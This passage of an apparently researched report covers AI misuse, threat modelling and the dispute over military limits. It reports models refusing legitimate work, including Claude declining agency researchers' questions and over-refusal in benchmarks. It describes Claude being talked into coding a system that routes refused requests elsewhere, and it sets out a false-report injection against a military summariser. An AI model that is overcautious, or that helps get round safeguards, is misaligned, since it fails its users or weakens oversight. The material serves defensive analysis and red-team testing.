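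Some sellers conceal which model they are selling. Xanthorox, an underground service, advertised a custom AI system that ran on its own machines and could write malware. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini, and disabled the accounts involved. Google concludes that criminals struggle to build their own models and depend on mature commercial ones. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Even a criminal's sincere claim about which model he used is therefore weak evidence.

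Stolen keys and resellers let attackers get around access controls, regional blocks and bans. They don't usually change what the model will answer, because it refuses the same requests from a thief using an ordinary customer's key as it does from the customer. The biology platform got around both the blocks and the refusals. It hid its users' location and sent requests that Claude was likely to refuse to a more permissive competitor. Its operator got Claude to write much of the later code for this by describing the task as a way to reduce excessive refusals. Closing the account would not have stopped the platform for long, and neither would a better classifier on Claude, since refused requests went elsewhere.

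### Mapping 13,873 observations to ATT&CK

Individual cases are hard to compare, so Guru and colleagues at Anthropic looked for patterns across 832 of the accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to classify and used a common vocabulary, ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) bases on real-world observations.

The researchers wrote a summary of each account's activity, extracted the techniques and matched them to entries in the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. Malware development was among the most common uses of AI, appearing in 560 accounts (67%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

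Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues add these parts together instead of multiplying them, so malware that nobody has yet used still gets a score. The score measures how much attention a case deserves, not the chance that an attack will succeed.

Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for all accounts. Lateral movement is therefore a useful warning sign, but the finding may be partly circular because the researchers indicate that their scoring gives extra weight to such activities. They also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in higher-risk accounts during the year.

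The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to the danger. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques together and chose the next step. Version 18 of ATT&CK, which the researchers used, had no entries for this kind of orchestration, for an AI system's decisions to change course during an attack, or for attacks that it carries out without human intervention.

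MITRE has since filled some of the gaps. According to the security company SCYTHE, version 19 added techniques for generating content and querying public AI services, and an entry on an AI-orchestrated campaign. In October 2026, MITRE released version 20, which added more AI-related techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. These additions make it easier to record that an attacker used AI, but a list of techniques may still not show how much of the attack ran by itself.

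New versions also complicate comparisons over time. Guru and colleagues found "defense evasion" in 84.4% of accounts, but in April MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. To compare next year's figures with these, an analyst will have to reclassify the old observations.

Defenders can cover more of an AI-assisted attack by using ATLAS alongside ATT&CK. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group used ATLAS to record jailbreaks, services that relay access to AI models, and malware that contains an AI agent, and used ATT&CK for the more traditional parts of the same operations.

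### Does "no misuse seen" mean the safeguards work?

All the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most heavily guarded models. In the other areas the report covered, the only case involving either model was one of distillation. The report mentions the models' strong safeguards in the same sentence as the cyber finding, so a reader could easily conclude that the safeguards explain the absence of malicious cyber activity.

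Attackers had little opportunity to misuse Fable 5 or Mythos during the nine months the report covers. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, because of its June release and suspension, and Mythos was open only to selected organisations. Some investigations may also take longer than two months, so misuse that began in July could still have been undiscovered in September.

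Attackers also had little reason to try to get past Fable 5's classifiers, because GTG-20006 and the others broke into well-defended organisations using less guarded models. The safeguards deserve some credit if attackers avoided Fable because of the classifiers, but not if they avoided it because of its price or never considered it.

The biology cases are better evidence that safeguards can obstruct people. A bird flu researcher did all the work with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic attributes to the classifiers on its stronger models. The operator of the biology platform complained about Claude's refusals and built a system to get around them. But both cases began before Fable 5's release, and obstruction in biology doesn't show that the cyber classifiers work equally well.

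Some misuse may have gone undetected. The classifiers that block requests also help to alert investigators, so an attacker who fools a classifier may avoid both refusal and investigation. The cases investigators find will therefore tend to be ones where the safeguards worked at least once. Some services also keep no record of conversations, and the biology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests. This is less of a problem for Fable 5, because Anthropic keeps its traffic for 30 days.

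The count depends on how Anthropic classifies attackers whose requests move between models. The software usually passes Fable 5's blocked requests to an Opus model, so an attacker who began on Fable 5 could be recorded as an Opus user.

Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and says they are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. The statement that "no malicious activity was found" could refer to those cases or to everything its investigators examined. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that Fable 5 is safe, especially after the June suspension. But it also chose to publish several failures of its safeguards on other models, and these are more convincing than the finding of no malicious activity because they count against its interest.

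Bayes' rule shows how much the clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an official initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the safeguards work. If they work, the chance of a report with no misuse is 95%. If they don't, the chance is still 60%, because the model is new, older models are good enough for most attackers and investigators miss some cases. After a clean report, the probability that the safeguards work is

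0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.5) ≈ 61%

If the model were popular with attackers and closely monitored, there might be only a 10% chance of a clean report if the safeguards had failed. A clean report would then raise the probability that the safeguards work to about 90%. The official therefore needs to know how likely investigators were to find misuse if it existed.

Developers could help by publishing how many suspicious requests each model received and how many its safeguards blocked, as a share of its total use. A hundred blocked attempts and no known successes would be much stronger evidence than no attempts at all. An outside body such as AISI or CAISI could check a sample of the records, including conversations that no classifier had flagged.

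Evidence from victims would be more independent, because it doesn't come through the developer's own detectors. Suppose companies that investigate break-ins identify 20 campaigns that used a developer's models, and the developer had already found 15 of them. If the developer has found 60 campaigns altogether, and the two groups search independently, the estimated total is

60 × 20 / 15 = 80

The developer would then be missing about a quarter, and probably more, since a careful attacker may escape both groups. It is also hard to tell from a victim's computer which model an attacker used. When Google's analysts found the zero-day exploit, the style of the code convinced them that an AI model had helped. They didn't think the model was Gemini, but they didn't name another.

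Planted tests would avoid that problem. With the developer's permission, outside testers could open ordinary accounts and run staged campaigns against practice networks, without telling the investigators which accounts were theirs. Some testers could split their tasks, and others could connect through a reseller's relay. A later report of no misuse would deserve considerable weight if the investigators had found 18 of 20 such campaigns on Fable 5, but very little if they had found only three.

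## Threat modelling and red teaming in defence and national security

Armed forces and intelligence agencies try to stop attackers from misusing commercial models, and also use these models themselves. Their adversaries are usually more patient than criminals, who often move on if an attack takes too long. A foreign intelligence service can spend a year learning how one headquarters writes its reports, then wait until a mistake would do the most damage.

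Secrecy also removes some of the usual defences. If a developer can't read the conversations on a classified network, it can't monitor accounts for suspicious patterns. Outside researchers can't attack the finished system and publish what they find. The military therefore has to do much of the monitoring and testing itself.

Needless refusals also do more harm in military use than in public use. If a military assistant refuses to process a report because it mentions explosives, a commander may never learn about the explosives, whereas a member of the public whose question is wrongly refused by a chatbot loses a little time. A military threat model should therefore list needless refusals among the harmful outcomes.

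### A false note among the field reports

Suppose an army is delivering food after a flood, and its headquarters uses an AI assistant to summarise 40 field reports a day. Two patrols report one morning that the north bridge is damaged. An adversary who wants to delay the food takes over a local contractor's email account and sends a report saying that the bridge is sound and that the morning's damage reports were part of a training exercise. The assistant leaves the patrols' reports out of its summary, and the commander reads that the north bridge is open.

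The adversary has planted false context through the same route as a prompt injection. His report contains no instructions for the assistant, so a filter that looks for hidden instructions could miss it. A human analyst might also believe the false report, but she might remember that nobody had scheduled an exercise.

Several checks could catch the false note:

- The software labels each report with its origin and accepts only the headquarters' own schedule as evidence of an exercise.
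- The summary links to the original reports and lists any that the assistant left out, with the reason. The commander can then see that it ignored two patrols on a contractor's word.
- The software repeats the summary without each source in turn. If removing the contractor changes "open" to "damaged", an analyst reads the originals.
- If a safeguard blocks a report, the summary shows a gap and someone reads the report by hand.

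An adversary who controls two contractors' accounts could defeat the third check, because removing either source would leave the other. For an important decision, someone still has to look at the bridge. Asking the commander to approve the route adds little protection if she sees only the summary.

A red team could test the assistant by adding false reports to old ones and counting how often the wrong answer reaches the commander. It should also add genuine warnings and count how many the assistant leaves out, because an assistant that ignored every contractor would do well on the first test but miss genuine warnings.

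### Government testing before release

Governments also test commercial models before public release. In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the security agencies a larger role in this testing. The order requires them to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

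Developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The government also has stronger powers, which it used ten days later to impose export controls on Fable 5.

The Commerce Department's CAISI was already testing unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It concentrated on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that Trump's order gives no specifics on safety testing.

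The administration finished the framework by early August but kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". Developers don't have to disclose that they took part, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies.

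Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but hiding the standards is harder to justify. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a model passed, or whether its developer released it despite a poor result.

CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year. Former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead to political interference in the centre's findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

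The British equivalent, AISI, has about eight times the budget and published new work in October and November. Altman told Axios that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improve.

Tests can cause incidents too, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed. In October, NIST, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, because an adversary directed them. A headquarters that recorded only control incidents could miss prompt injection attacks, so it needs a separate way to report them.

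### Testing by clinicians and on the battlefield

The Pentagon has also tested language models with the people who would use them. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a pilot on military medicine as part of the Pentagon's Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. Participants examined two uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions in a chatbot. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models. Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025) reports that they found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

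Clinicians have the expertise to notice when a summary omits an allergy, a mistake similar to omitting the patrols' reports. The pilot's 800 findings from 200 participants don't show how often the models failed, because that depends on how many attempts the participants made and how many findings were duplicates. Because the participants were medical experts, the pilot is better evidence about ordinary errors than about attacks by a hostile state.

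DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is addressing attacks on battlefield AI through its SABER programme. DARPA says researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. An enemy may have neither advantage, so these results don't necessarily show what would work in a real operation.

DARPA's SABER programme aims to develop operational red teaming for AI. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for tools to assess battlefield systems, including autonomous ground and air vehicles. The tests can include attacks on the system around a model, such as tampering with the environment it runs in.

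DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) limits the programme to discriminative AI, which classifies or detects things, such as vehicles in images. Language models are outside its scope, though DARPA accepts that some experience of attacking them could carry over. Even excellent results from SABER would therefore provide little evidence about the security of a language model used to summarise field reports.

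### Six conventional-weapons cases

Military users can also be the attackers. In its September report, Anthropic described six groups or individuals who used Claude for conventional weapons work or for related purchasing and intelligence.

| Who | Aim | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and longer-range missiles | Blocked many requests, banned the accounts and warned partners |
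| A user probably linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer | A specification and proposal for a defence against torpedoes | Banned the account |
| A probably freelance team in Russia | Software for a swarm of attack drones | Banned the accounts |
| A Chinese defence researcher | Software for electronic warfare and suppressing air defences | Banned the accounts |
| A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau | Civilian and military goods, partly by evading European trade controls | Banned the account and watched for new ones |
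| A Chinese defence intelligence writer | Public information on directed-energy weapons and their suppliers | Banned the account and watched for related ones |

The four groups that worked on weapons already had relevant expertise and equipment. The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of software engineers, so the main uplift it gained was probably extra labour. A safeguard designed to stop novices could easily fail to prevent this kind of help.

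The bans also came after the users had done a lot of work. The Yemeni cell test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon, but the cell had already built simulation software that doesn't need Claude. The Chinese defence researcher was running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

The buyer in Moscow was hard to detect because each of his requests for prices, suppliers and tender documents looked ordinary on its own, as with other split tasks. But his briefings to his director openly described evading trade controls.

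The user working on the torpedo defence claimed to be a manufacturer in the American defence sector. A real American manufacturer could have sent the same requests. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons design, so under that policy the model should refuse both users. A government that wants such work done needs different usage terms and a way to prove that a request comes from its own staff.

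Anthropic has since added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These could also block more legitimate questions about military history, arms control or bomb disposal.

### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Scale AI's *Fortress* describes FORTRESS, a benchmark that measures both unsafe answers and needless refusals. Scale AI, a company that evaluates models and supplies training data, had experts write more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, of which 500 are public. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence and terrorism, and criminal and financial activities. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. For example, an adversarial prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, while its counterpart asks for a historical account of it.

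Experts also wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each adversarial prompt, asking whether an answer contains particular pieces of usable information. Three AI models judge the answer, and the majority decides each question. The answer's score is the percentage of questions that get a "yes". The risk score is the average of these scores over all the adversarial prompts. A fourth model counts how many of 500 harmless prompts the tested model refuses.

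The table shows five of the 26 models for which Scale AI lists both scores. Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | Average risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with thinking | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 61.68 | 1.58% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least help with harmful prompts but refused about one in five harmless ones. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro both refused few harmless prompts, at nearly the same rate, but Gemini's risk score was two and a half times Claude 4 Opus's. A developer can therefore make a model much safer without making it refuse many more harmless prompts.

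These models date from 2024 and 2025. On Scale AI's newer chart, the best risk score is 8.24, with a margin of error of 1.93. Meta's Muse Spark scored 20.22 and Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking scored 20.52, a difference well within the margin of error. The chart doesn't include refusal rates, so readers can't tell whether a low score came from better judgement or from refusing more requests of every kind.

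Which model is better depends on who uses it. Let m be the share of requests that are malicious, A the risk score as a fraction, O the share of harmless requests refused, h the harm from a fully harmful answer and r the cost of a needless refusal. The average cost per request is

mAh + (1 − m)Or

When one request in 1,000 is malicious, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better choice than Claude 4 Opus only if a harmful answer is more than about 1,600 times as bad as a needless refusal. At a headquarters where only one request in 100,000 is malicious, that threshold rises to about 160,000. The headquarters would usually do better with Claude 4 Opus, the less cautious model, unless a single harmful answer could be catastrophic.

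This calculation assumes that real requests resemble those in the benchmark, which is doubtful for military work. The adversarial prompts are also single messages, so they don't test repeated attempts or harmful requests split into parts. A defence ministry would need its own pairs of harmless and harmful requests, such as a request to summarise a report of an explosion and a request for help causing one.

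Scale AI has also worked with CAISSI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose purpose is ambiguous. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale AI tested about 30 models and found that they answered most questions even when they identified a possible dual use. Many such questions are legitimate, so answering isn't necessarily a mistake. But the researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, and they didn't find that pattern.

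### Who decides the limits in military use

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over who has the right to decide what a military model should refuse. Counting refusals with a benchmark can't resolve that question.

MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* explains that the Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and negotiations failed. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business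 with the company, even outside military work.

The case for the state rests on responsibility and reliability. An elected government, not its software supplier, answers for a military operation. A commander also has to know in advance what her tools will do, and she can't pause an operation to negotiate with a company. If the law permits the operation, a private firm's disapproval seems a poor reason for a tool to stop working.

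On 25 September, the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit accepted much of this reasoning and upheld one designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic had also claimed that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that a judge in the majority had called the technology a "fundamental black box" at a hearing in May.

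The case for the developer begins with the fact that a lawful use may be unsafe. A developer may know that its model makes too many mistakes to select targets unsupervised, even if no law forbids that use. The law may also permit forms of surveillance that legislators never imagined. Suppliers can normally decline work, and a government that dislikes the terms can buy from someone else.

Seventeen former national security officials also argued in a court filing on 20 October that no company can keep a commitment to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. They warned that the government could lose access to advanced models, citing the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos.

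Anthropic had won in California in August. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the California court found the government had misused a different statute and had unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly. The D.C. Circuit concluded that failed contract negotiations, rather than Anthropic's speech, had led to the designation. It also held that the statute before it, unlike the one in the California case, doesn't require the supplier to be malicious, though the dissenting judge thought it does.

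The Pentagon's fear of an unexpected refusal is a stronger argument against unpredictable models than against limits in a contract. Commanders can plan around a contract's exclusion of autonomous weapons because they know about it beforehand, but a refusal learned in training may come without warning. Dropping the contract terms wouldn't remove that danger, because a model sold for all lawful uses can also refuse or fail unexpectedly. Testing on realistic military requests would reduce the danger. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals that the court cited.

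The D.C. Circuit also worried about the supplier's control over its product. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, but the court thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It makes sense to include the supplier in a military threat model, because an intruder or a dishonest employee there could also change the software. A ministry can test each update on an isolated copy, keep the previous version and have a second supplier ready. These precautions would help against sudden changes but might not reveal a harmful tendency present from the start.

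The state has the better claim to decide which lawful operations it carries out, and it can reasonably reject a product whose limits get in the way. That gives the Pentagon a good reason not to buy Claude, but not a good reason to stop a contractor from using it in unrelated civilian work, as the original ban did. The claim of a serious security risk is harder to accept because the NSA was still working with Anthropic, as Insurance Journal reported in June. The D.C. Circuit, however, regarded the government's continued use of Claude as limited and did not find it persuasive.

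On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. While the ruling stands, contractors covered by the statute may have to identify where they use Claude in government work, report it and stop if the Pentagon tells them to.
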